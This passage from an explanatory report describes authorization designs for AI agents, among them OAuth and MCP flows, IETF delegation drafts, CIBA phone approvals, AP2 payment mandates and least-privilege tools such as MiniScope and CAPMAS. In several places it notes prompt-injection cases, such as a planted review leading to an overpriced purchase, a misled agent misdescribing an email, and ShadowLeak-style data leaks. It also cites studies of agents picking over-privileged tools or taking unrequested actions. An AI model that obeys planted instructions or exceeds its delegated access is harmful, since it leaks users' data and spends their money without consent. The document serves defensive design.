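- The delegation token links the two. It contains a reference to each of the other tokens, such as a hash, along with an expiry time and any limits on what the agent may do. The employee signs it.

If her mail service supported this design, it would check a request as follows:

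1. It checks the OpenID Provider's signature on the ID token.
2. It checks that the agent-ID token is genuine.
3. It checks the employee's signature on the delegation token and compares the references inside with the other two tokens. If a different agent presents her delegation, the references do not match and the check fails.
4. It checks that the delegation is still valid and covers the request.

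The agent-ID token matters when a service would otherwise treat an agent as if it had its user's abilities. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process video, so it makes a diagnosis from the text alone. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have asked a human to review the video.

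South and colleagues do not trust limits written in ordinary language alone, so they propose that a model translate an instruction such as "read the project folders but not the financial ones" into exact access rules. The user checks these rules and the service enforces them. The user may miss a bad translation, and a planted instruction could influence how the model translates.

The design also has drawbacks for privacy and convenience. The employee might have to sign in for every service her agent uses, and the OpenID Provider could follow the agent from one service to the next. Most people also have no key for signing documents, so in practice the agent's provider might keep one for the employee. A valid signature would then show that the provider's software approved the delegation, which is much weaker evidence in a dispute with that provider.

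### Inside one company and beyond it

South later edited the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, which describes a case that existing OAuth handles well. An employee's assistant queries the company's customer database, updates a project tracker and searches an internal knowledge base. One identity provider signs people in to all three, and the IT department sets the permissions in one place.

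This arrangement doesn't work when the assistant also needs an outside market-research service, because that service doesn't share the company's identity provider and can't inspect the machine the agent runs on. Even the expense errand involves three organizations: the agent's provider, the mail service and the operator of the expense site.

South also found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a whole team. If an agent in a shared chat channel can read salary data because the finance director is allowed to, anyone in the channel might be able to get that data by asking the agent.

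Chains of agents are even harder, because the mail service should be able to trace a request back to the employee even if the agent's provider lets another company's software fetch the hotel receipts and extract the amounts.

Token exchange, which can give that company a narrower token, keeps control in one place and makes cancelling simpler, but each step in the chain requires another request to the authorization server. Macaroons and Biscuits, two newer token formats, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. To make a macaroon, the mail service takes a secret key K and computes

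s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier),

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. The provider receives the identifier and s₀. To add a restriction r₁, such as "only these three messages", it computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁)

and passes on the identifier, r₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The mail service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the request obeys r₁. The other company can add restrictions of its own. It can't remove r₁, because it would need s₀, and there is no practical way to work that out from s₁.

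South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. The mail service has no list of the narrower copies. It can refuse all of them by checking every request against a list of cancelled originals, but it can't easily cancel only the copy that the other company holds. One precaution is to limit how many times a token can be used, as well as how long it lasts. A token good for three reads would be of little use to a thief once the agent had fetched the three receipts.

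### How MCP handles authorization

MCP, the protocol for connecting models to outside tools, had no authentication at first. It has since adopted OAuth 2.1, and the current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July. An MCP server offers tools or data, and an MCP client connects to it on the agent's behalf. If the employee's mail service ran an MCP server, connecting to it would go like this:

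1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns the address of a document about itself, usually with the scopes the request needs.
2. The client reads in that document which authorization server issues tokens for the mail server. It fetches that server's details and records its identifier.
3. The client needs an identifier of its own. The preferred method is now a web address at which the client publishes a description of itself.
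4. The client sends the employee's browser to the authorization server with a PKCE challenge, the scopes it wants and the address of the mail server it wants to use.
5. The employee approves. Her browser returns with a code and, in most cases, the authorization server's identifier. If this differs from the one the client recorded, the client has to stop.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token, again naming the mail server.
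7. The client sends the token with every request. The mail server must check that the authorization server issued the token for it and must reject any other token.
8. If the agent later tries something the token doesn't cover, the server replies with the missing scopes, and the client can ask the employee to approve them.

The new method in step 3 replaces one that let any client register itself on the spot. MCP now keeps the old method only for older servers. South had criticised it for creating large numbers of anonymous clients that no one was accountable for.

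The check in step 5 protects against an attacker who gets the client to attribute a response to the wrong server. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a post by the security vendor Tigera, explains that MCP is unusually exposed to this attack because one client may deal with a dozen authorization servers at once. A related rule in Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids a client from reusing credentials from one authorization server at another.

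The rule in step 7 also forbids a server from passing on the client's token, so a third-party MCP server that connects to Gmail needs a separate Gmail token. In October 2025, South noted that MCP had not fully standardized how a server gets such a token, and that developers often built their own solutions.

Step 8 follows least privilege at the start of a task but less so later. The client should request the new scopes along with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that starts with permission to read mail and later gets permission to send it will normally keep both, even if it needed to send only one message.

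Authorization is optional for MCP servers. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client should take their credentials from the environment, which is where the coding assistant that leaked passwords found them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads show how widely developers use MCP, but not how many servers check a token's audience. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the official Ruby kit passes every conformance test for the July version, but a developer can still build a server that skips the audience check.

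These rules do not make the token name the agent. The client identifier usually refers to an application such as Claude Desktop, and South considers that insufficient to identify an agent.

### Putting the agent on the consent screen

Several Internet-Drafts at the IETF propose ways to fill this gap. These are working documents that anyone may submit, and they lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. A draft is not a standard, even after an IETF working group adopts it.

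The simplest proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), adds two items to the authorization-code flow. When the application sends the employee to the mail service, it includes the agent's identifier. The consent screen should then show her the application, the agent and the scopes. When the application exchanges the code for an access token, it also sends a token that proves the agent's identity. The mail service checks that this is the agent the employee approved and names both the agent and the employee in the access token.

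Ordinary token exchange can produce a similar token, but it has no step where the user approves the agent. The draft also has gaps, because it lets the mail service decide whether to show a consent screen and doesn't specify how the agent gets the token that proves its identity.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026) that agents mostly need existing standards in the right combination. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and give it one stable identifier and short-lived credentials bound to a cryptographic key. They call static API keys an "antipattern" and forbid giving the language model access to any credential.

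The two drafts name the agent in different token fields. In Senarath and Dissanayaka's token, the "act" field names the agent and another field names the application. Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent itself as the OAuth client, so its name goes in the "client_id" field. A mail service that received both kinds of token would have to check both fields to find out which agent had called. McGuinness's draft is an attempt to settle such differences.

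### Letting the employer approve the connection

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, removes the consent screen instead of adding to it. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, designed it for applications that already rely on the same identity provider for single sign-on. If the employee's company used it for her work mailbox:

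1. She signs in to the agent through her company's identity provider, which gives the agent's provider an ID token for her.
2. The agent's provider sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for access to her mail.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider issues an ID-JAG, a short signed statement addressed to the mail service's authorization server. It names the employee and the application.
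4. The mail service checks the statement, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

In an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications, the company's identity provider is not informed. With ID-JAG, it receives each request for a new grant and can refuse it. Under ID-JAG, an administrator would have had to make the decision that the Vercel employee made alone by pressing "Allow All". But if an administrator approves too broad a connection, the approval applies to every employee the policy covers. ID-JAG also has an optional field for structured permissions, so an expense site that supported the field could receive the 400-euro limit.

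In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced in June that an MCP extension built on this grant was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it. The extension responds to companies' complaints about repeated consent prompts. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that in Claude, an administrator authorizes a connection once and employees get it the first time they sign in. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, supports the extension in a private beta and still issues its own limited tokens. According to Model Context Protocol, the extension is never active by default. The grant itself is still a draft.

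| Draft | Latest known revision | Status at the IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the consent screen (Senarath and Dissanayaka) | 25 August 2025 | Individual draft; expired in February 2026, with no working group behind it |
| Common format for the "act" field (McGuinness) | 30 April 2026 | Individual draft; that revision ran until 1 November 2026 |
| Agents as workloads (Kasselman and colleagues) | 6 July 2026 | The WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of running programs, adopted it; draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it |
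| ID-JAG (Parecki and colleagues) | 21 May 2026 | OAuth working group draft, meant to become a standard; that revision ran until 22 November 2026 |

### Approving on a phone

Consent screens and company policies both set permissions in advance. Suppose the agent finds only two of the three receipts and needs to email the hotel for the third while the employee is on a train. Its token lets it read mail but not send it.

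Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a finished OpenID specification, covers this case. The agent's provider asks the mail service directly for permission to send, naming the employee and including a short message about the purpose. The mail service sends a notification to her phone, where she approves or refuses. The provider can check repeatedly for the answer, wait for a signal that the answer is ready, or have the mail service deliver the token. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with the two receipts it has.

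Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click in the agent's own window is not authorization by itself and must lead to a grant from the authorization server. With CIBA, the mail service sends nothing until the employee has approved.

The message on her phone may still mislead her, because its text comes from the agent's provider. An agent that has followed a planted instruction could describe a harmful email as a note to the hotel. The mail service can protect her better by also displaying the exact permission it is about to grant. South suggests saving approval requests for unusual or risky actions. Kasselman and colleagues note that only the client can start a CIBA request, which does not suit every case where the need for approval arises partway through a task.

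### One token for the mailbox

If the employee's mail service followed Senarath and Dissanayaka's design, the token for her errand might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "mail-service",
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "azp": "agent-provider",
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent-17" },
  "aud": "mail-api",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "iat": 1774884600,
  "exp": 1774886400,
  "jti": "t-90c3"
}
```

The "azp" field names the application and "jti" this particular token. The mail service issued it at 15:30 UTC on 30 March 2026, and it expires at 16:00. When the agent opens a message, the service can write a log entry such as:

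```
15:41:07  user=employee-4821  agent=expense-agent-17
          app=agent-provider  action=read message 58213
          decision=allowed  token=t-90c3
```

Kasselman and colleagues also propose that the log record any risk assessment behind the decision and any later cancellation, with its cause. They require logs that reveal tampering.

Because the token has separate fields for the user, the application and the agent, the mail service can choose how much to cancel:

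| The mail service cancels | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Token t-90c3 | Requests with that token | The provider can get a new one if it has a refresh token |
| The employee's grant to expense-agent-17 | That agent's access to her mail | Her own login and her other agents |
| Every grant to agent-provider | All of that provider's agents, for all its users | Other providers' agents |

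After the Drift theft, Salesforce and Salesloft took the equivalent of the action in the last row. The action in the middle row is new, because a mail service may be unable to tell a provider's agents apart when they use ordinary OAuth tokens. The mail service could also notify other companies through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID system for sharing security events. A company that receives a signal should discard the tokens it has stored.

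The log would be useful evidence if the employee disputed what her agent had read, but it would not show why the agent opened a message. ShadowLeak would have produced log entries with the right user, the right agent and a valid scope. Someone who stole a copy of the token would also appear as expense-agent-17 until 16:00, unless the service had bound the token to a key.

### Sites that issue no tokens

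None of this helps with the expense site, which has no authorization server and so can't issue or read a delegated token. The same is true of any site that a person can use only through a browser.

A gateway can connect the agent to an older system. The agent presents a token that names it and the employee, and the gateway checks the token, records the request and exchanges the token for the API key or other old credential that the system requires. This gives the employer a log that names both the agent and the employee, as long as every request goes through the gateway, but the older system still receives only the old credential. For the expense site, the gateway would have to sign in as the employee, much as a credential broker does.

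Signed browser requests are another partial solution. South compares Web Bot Auth, which OpenAI's cloud browser uses, to a passport. A site can check the signature without building an API, but the signature identifies only the provider and does not record what the employee delegated.

South and colleagues propose that sites use robots.txt, the file that lists their rules for automated visitors, to direct agents to a separate entrance where they can present their credentials. Agents would not have to guess where to go, but someone would still have to build the entrance.

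The operator of an expense site has a reason to build an MCP server because it sells to employers, and an employer that wants separate records for its agents can ask for the server in the next contract. Amazon's shoppers have no such contract to negotiate, and Amazon has gone to court to keep an outside agent out of its store.

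## Approvals and payment limits signed by the user, 2026

A customer could sign a statement of what an agent may buy, such as one suitcase for at most 150 euros. The shop and the card company would check the agent's order against the statement, so the agent would not need access to the customer's account through a password or session cookie. In April 2026 Google and Mastercard handed designs of this kind to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

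### FIDO's working groups

On 28 April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group to write rules for agents that act for users. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Amazon was suing Perplexity over such an agent at the time. FIDO also asked its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, to write specifications for purchases by agents.

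According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the authentication group wants users to be able to let agents sign in for them without giving the agents raw credentials. It also wants users to have a record of what happened and a way to withdraw access, and services to be able to check that an agent is acting for an authenticated user and within set limits. The payments group is working on purchases within boundaries that the user controls.

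Google is transferring ownership of its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to FIDO, Biometric Update reported, and Mastercard contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent. The payments group will start from both and may change them.

FIDO still describes its agent specifications as under development. Glenbrook's *Building the Trust Layer for Agentic Payments with AP2 and Verifiable Intent* quotes one of FIDO's explanatory posts, on combining the two contributions. FIDO has also released working documents for digital wallets, which could hold the credentials that users sign with. Biometric Update reported that speakers at FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference, held from 19 to 21 October, wanted traceable evidence of what agents do. The speakers, including one from the US standards agency NIST, recommended tying an agent's actions to a person's biometrics and checking that the person is really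 there.

### Buying with the user present

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 alongside the transfer to FIDO. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the protocol treats every AI agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary code must do all the checking, even where an AI agent handles the rest of the conversation.

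AP2 uses two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, often a digital wallet, which holds the user's card details. The card network and the shop's payment processor may also receive the Payment Mandate.

Suppose the employee's old suitcase broke on her trip, and she asks her agent to find a new one while she has her phone in her hand. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

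1. The agent fills a cart at the shop. The shop signs a description of the order, including the price of 139 euros.
2. The agent asks her wallet which cards she can use and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls. This could be her wallet app or part of her phone's operating system.
4. The screen shows her the purchase. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates with her key.
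5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet checks it, sometimes together with the card network, and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the mandate with its current order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

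Both mandates contain the same value,

order hash = BASE64URL(SHA-256(signed order)),

so an agent cannot get her approval for one cart and use the payment for another. The hash also keeps the item list from the card network, which sees the amount and the shop but not the goods. Since a network could try to guess an order by hashing likely carts, the shop's signature has to include a random element. If she later disputes the purchase, an investigator can match the two mandates by their hash.

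AP2's designers concede that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job when the user is present.

### Buying while the user is away

Version 0.2 also lets the employee sign "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. Each mandate names the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.

When the agent later finds a suitcase, the shop signs the order as before. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own private key and presents them with the open ones. The wallet checks the employee's signature, the agent's signature, the amount and the shop. The card network does the same if it takes part. The shop checks the limits on the goods. If any of them does not recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as failed, and can ask for the employee's direct approval.

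The agent reveals only the limits each check needs. If the user allowed five shops, the shop that gets the order does not learn about the other four.

A hosted agent's private key would normally be on its provider's server or with a company that signs for the provider. A thief who took control of the key could spend only within the limits the agent's users had already signed. AP2 also has a simpler option, in which the provider shows the user its own approval screen and then signs the mandates itself. With this option, a thief who could use the provider's signing key might forge approvals for any of the provider's customers. The signature would also be weaker evidence against the provider, as with a delegation token that the provider signs.

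### 150 euros, one kind of shop, 48 hours

Suppose the employee signs at 16:00 UTC on Monday 30 March 2026. She allows at most 150 euros, only at luggage shops, for 48 hours. The price limit is 15,000 cents, and the expiry time is

1774886400 + 48 × 3600 = 1775059200,

or 16:00 on Wednesday.

The shop category is harder, because version 0.2 has no such limit. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits only for named merchants and listed products. The protocol lets anyone define a new type of limit, and a wallet could probably check this one, since card networks already sort shops into categories. But until a wallet has added support, it would have to refuse the agent's purchase or ask the employee to approve it. For now she would have to list shops by name. In simplified form, her open Payment Mandate would contain:

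```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 15000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Luggage shop A", "Luggage shop B"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of her open Checkout Mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "iat": 1774886400,
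  "exp": 1775059200
}
```

| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a 139-euro suitcase from shop A on Tuesday | Goes through | It is within every limit |
| The agent chooses a 189-euro suitcase | The wallet refuses | 18,900 cents is over the limit |
| The agent pays 120 euros to an unlisted shop | The wallet refuses | The shop is not on her list |
| The agent orders on Wednesday at 18:00 | The wallet refuses | The mandate expired two hours earlier |
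| A thief copies the open mandates | The wallet refuses | The thief lacks the agent's private key |
| Someone attaches the payment to another order | The processor refuses | The order hashes differ |
| A planted review persuades the agent to pay 149 euros for a suitcase that costs 60 elsewhere | Goes through | It is within every limit |
| The agent sends the suitcase to a stranger's address | Goes through, unless the shop objects | AP2 defines no limit on the delivery address |
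| The agent places two orders of 140 euros each | Depends on the agent's software and the wallet | AP2 allows the wallet to reject the second order but does not require it to |

AP2's designers accept that an agent may make a poor purchase and rely on the limits to cap the loss. The lack of a limit on the delivery address is a more serious gap, because Zenity's demonstration on Amazon involved sending an order to a new address. A shop could refuse to send an agent's order to a new address, or someone could define a limit on delivery addresses.

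The employee could also list acceptable products, which would stop the agent from buying a handbag at the luggage shop. But the list uses product identifiers, so she or the agent would have to choose the candidate suitcases before she signed. That removes much of the reason for sending an agent to look while she is away.

AP2 forbids the agent's software to sign a second order until it holds a receipt rejecting the first, and that check has to run in ordinary code that the language model cannot influence. AP2 also provides a budget for repeated purchases, which would add a check outside the agent. With a budget of 150 euros, the wallet would keep a running total and refuse the second order because two orders of 140 euros come to 280. AP2 defines the price limit in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and the budget example seems to be in dollars rather than cents.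 A program that mixed up the units could set a limit a hundred times too high.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to work with AP2. The FIDO Alliance describes a tamper-resistant record that combines the customer's verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction.

The record has up to three layers. According to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs the identity layer, which links the customer to her card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the second layer, which contains her instructions and limits. If she is present, she confirms the final values in this layer and the agent only forwards the record. If she is away, the agent chooses the product and adds a third layer for the purchase, according to a copy of the project's description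 on Ecosyste.ms.

For the suitcase purchase, the main difference from AP2's provider-signed option is that the chain starts with her bank. The Paypers adds that when the agent acts alone, the shop gets enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation. If the shop checked that information, it could question a strange delivery address.

### Specifications, samples and one reported payment

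AP2 has a public specification and sample code, including an example of a card purchase made while the user is absent. Mastercard has published the Verifiable Intent specification and a first reference implementation. PPC Land reported at the launch that the interfaces for using it with Agent Pay, Mastercard's service for agent payments, were still to come. ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Mastercard and Santander completed Europe's first live payment by an AI agent in March. One such payment shows that the banking side can work, but it is little evidence of how such payments would work in everyday shops.

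A third effort in the card industry comes from EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards. It has released a draft framework for agent payments and is asking for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies in a card payment register and look up what the customer authorized, before, during and after the transaction.

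McConvey (2026), in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, described new shopping agents arriving in September while the standards bodies were still working.

### Objections

Signed limits may not spare people many prompts. If the employee sets a limit of 150 euros and the only good suitcase costs 152, the agent has to ask her again. If she signs for 300 to avoid this, a bad purchase can cost twice as much. The shop, the wallet and the card issuer can each ask for confirmation as well. If she starts approving them without reading, her signature no longer shows that she made a decision. Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, wants delegation that works without constant intervention, but the specifications leave open how often a user should have to approve. PYMNTS found that 56% of consumers would let agents search and compare products but only 37% would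 let them authorize payments, so many may prefer to approve each purchase.

Vague instructions are a harder problem, because a signature can only protect what someone has written down exactly. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most 1,000 dollars. The price fits one of the defined limits, but "close to the main stage" does not, unless the user lists acceptable seats in advance. The specification does not cover how the agent turns the request into limits. The user sees the limits before signing but may miss a mistake, as with the access rules in South and colleagues' design.

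The signed record can help or hurt the user in a dispute. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of FIS, which supplies technology to banks, said the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it. If the wallet let through a 189-euro suitcase that was over the user's limit, the mandate would show that the wallet should have refused. If the agent bought a bad suitcase for 149 euros, within the limit, the same mandate would help the bank argue that the user had authorized the purchase. Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent leave the rules for resolving disputes to others.

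In *FIDO's Agentic Commerce Blueprint Is a Major Step Forward*, Soffio (2026) objects that neither scheme establishes who is behind an agent. Soffio works for Prove, which sells identity checks and so would benefit if FIDO agreed. The objection seems strongest where the agent's provider signs for the user, and weaker for Verifiable Intent because its identity layer comes from a bank that knows its customer.

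AP2 works only at shops that have adopted it, which means signing their orders, checking the mandates and issuing receipts. At other shops, the agent can fall back to the ordinary checkout, where it again needs a login or a card number. Shops have a reason to adopt AP2, because a signed mandate is evidence against a customer who later denies an order. But PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so a shop may have to support several, and a small one may support none.

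AP2's design also allows for mandates that cover actions other than payments, such as the employee's expense claim, but these too would work only if the site's operator supported them.

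## What least-privilege access for agents requires

A signed mandate can cap what an agent spends on a suitcase because the wallet checks each order against it. The employee's original errand, finding three hotel receipts and filing one expense claim, needs comparable limits on reading mail and submitting a form. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, the agent should have only the access the errand requires. Someone has to specify that access, and some system has to refuse everything else.

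### The overlap of three sets

Treat each kind of authority as a set of permitted actions, including any limits on their object, amount or time. The agent's effective authority should then be

A = U ∩ D ∩ N,

where U is everything the user may do, D is what she delegated to the agent, and N is what the task needs. The symbol ∩ means overlap, so an action belongs to A only if it belongs to all three sets. If her receipts come to 380 euros, the errand looks like this:

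| Set | Mailbox | Expense site |
|---|---|---|
| U, what she may do | Read, send and delete any message; change the settings | See all her claims; file new ones of any amount; change the bank account that receives her refunds |
| D, what she delegated | Read messages about the trip | Fill in and file one claim of at most 400 euros |
| N, what the task needs | Read three receipts | Fill in and file one claim for 380 euros, with three attachments |
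| A, the overlap | Read three receipts | Fill in and file that claim |

If the receipts came to 430 euros, the task would need a claim she had not delegated, so the agent would have to stop or ask her.

The credential the agent uses permits another set, G. Under the gmail.readonly scope, G covers every message in the mailbox. With her session cookie on the expense site, G is all of U. A misled agent, or someone who steals the credential, can do anything in G, even if it is outside A. If G lacks part of N, the task fails.

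U already exists in the access rules of the mail service and the expense site. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add D without rewriting those rules, by putting a delegation check on top of an organization's existing checks and requiring each request to pass both. N is harder to determine because nobody has written it down when the task begins, and it depends on how the agent does the work. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that even an exact permission optimizer grants too much if it starts from an unnecessarily intrusive plan. The agent could read the amounts off the receipts itself or send the receipts to another company's scanning service. The second plan might need every permission requested, but the first gets the claim filed with less disclosure.

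Limits can also apply at several points in an agent's work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the recipient or amount in the call, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. An audit of agent frameworks, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), found that the frameworks it examined restrict which tools a model may call but do not, by default, authorize each call.

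The formula does not account for permissions that are dangerous in combination. Reading mail and opening web pages may both belong to A, but together they can leak data, as in ShadowLeak. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore uses a list of combinations that company policy forbids, along with a permission ceiling for the agent's role and a classifier that estimates what the task needs.

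### Seven parts, and what governments recommend

Keeping G close to A, and ending it on time, takes several things at once:

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | The site cannot give the agent fewer rights than the employee |
| Narrow permissions | An agent that needs three receipts can read the whole mailbox |
| A short life | A signed-in browser stays on the provider's server for weeks after the task |
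| No credential in the model's view | The model can repeat a password in its output or in a log |
| Approval of consequential acts | A planted instruction can lead straight to a payment |
| Logs that name the agent | An investigator cannot separate the agent's actions from hers |
| Working revocation | Access that she has withdrawn continues until the credential expires |

Ibrahim and Li's requirements cover much of this list and add that access should depend on context. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mail only while it runs inside the company's network.

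Government guidance supports least privilege but includes little that is specific to agents. The security controls of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies must apply, require least privilege for users and for "processes acting on behalf of users", a phrase that fits agents well. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The centre invited comment on questions including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

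Companies have gone further in their own products. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on least privilege for AI agents recommends giving each agent a managed identity and roles that grant only the necessary access. A managed identity is an account that the cloud platform creates for a program and whose credentials the platform manages. Microsoft sells such identities, but the advice agrees with NIST's older rule. The approach works inside one company's cloud and does not cover an outside expense site.

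### Working out what a task needs

Zhou and Zhang sort current research by what a system does: derive restrictions from a task, tie permissions to an identity, check individual actions, or control where data goes afterwards. One system, MiniScope, derives restrictions from the agent's own plan and also holds the user's credentials as a go-between. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a request as follows:

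1. The agent sends MiniScope a plan listing the calls it intends to make.
2. A solver finds the least set of OAuth scopes that covers those calls, taking into account what the user has already granted.
3. MiniScope asks the user for any missing scope. She can allow it once, for this session or always, or refuse it.
4. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes and, if the call passes, adds the real credential and forwards it.

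The solver minimizes

Σ cost(s) · x(s),

where x(s) is 1 if it chooses scope s and 0 if it does not, and at least one chosen scope must permit each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of API methods it permits. A simple lookup would not do, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are available through more than one route in its tree of scopes, and scope names can mislead.

Suppose an email tells the employee's agent to reply and then delete the message. The agent only has permission to read, so MiniScope has to ask her for permission to send and delete, and she can refuse. But if she had already granted that permission, MiniScope would allow the deletion, because it does not check whether a call within a granted scope makes sense.

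Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on ten real applications, using requests written by a language model, and compared it with asking models to choose the scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the minimal set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. When the first three made mistakes, they mostly gave the agent more access than it needed. These models are a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, a solver can find the minimal set with certainty, and MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

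Developers also request broader permissions than their agents need. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested in 2025 with the minimum needed for their advertised actions, and found that six of the nine connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough, and it could modify and delete mail although the interface described it as read-only. Claude's Gmail connector requested only what it needed, but its file-storage connector requested scopes covering 45 methods when it needed 27.

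"Least" privilege can be ambiguous when neither of two scopes contains the other. For example, one might give full access to a single folder and another access to the headers of every message. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), which measures how far real scopes can be ranked from narrow to broad, notes that MiniScope settles such cases through its cost model. That model counts methods, which is a rough measure of harm, because a scope with one method that empties a mailbox scores lower than a scope with ten that read a calendar.

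CAPMAS estimates the needed permissions from the user's request, before the agent has a plan. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, trained a small text model to match requests with descriptions of permissions. It picks the closest matches, up to a fixed maximum, and stops early if the next match is much worse. On a set of 1,217 tools, where no request needed more than three, changing the maximum had these effects:

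| Maximum permissions per request | Requests that got everything they needed | Share of granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

When CAPMAS could grant at most ten permissions per request, about one request in eleven would have failed for lack of a permission, and three quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. A larger language model picking permissions from the tool descriptions chose all the necessary ones for only 37.4% of requests. CAPMAS still gives an agent far less access than the user has, since it granted under 0.5% of the permissions a request did not need. An administrator has to balance failed tasks against excess access, and the right balance in a real company may differ because the tests used synthetic requests.

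Agents also sometimes choose a tool with more privilege than the task needs when a lesser one is available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models did this more than 30% of the time. Goel's test agent ran shell commands in 40% of runs when reading and writing files was enough. Both results concern mistakes made without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control designs it reviews addresses such actions, which may fall entirely within the agent's permissions.

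### Brokers that approve one operation at a time

A broker keeps the credential from the model but may still do whatever the agent asks. *SUDP* compares existing designs. Secret managers and credential proxies keep the reusable secret from the agent, but they don't ask the user to authorize specific operations. Delegation tokens, such as the one South and colleagues proposed, record who authorized the agent, but the agent can reuse them.

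SUDP ties the user's approval to one described operation. Suppose the agent has to email the hotel for a missing receipt:

1. The agent writes an ordinary API request, with a placeholder where the secret belongs.
2. A component outside the agent turns the request into a fixed description, which includes the account, the action, the recipient and a hash of the message.
3. The employee's own device shows her the description. She approves with a passkey, which signs a hash of the description together with a one-time value and also helps to produce the key that unlocks the stored secret.
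4. The custodian, a program that keeps the locked secret, checks the signature, unlocks the secret, sends the email and returns the result.

If the agent changes the recipient after she approves, the signature no longer matches. A thief who copies the custodian's stored data gets only an encrypted secret, but one who can read the custodian's memory during step 4 could still get the secret itself, unless the custodian runs on special hardware.

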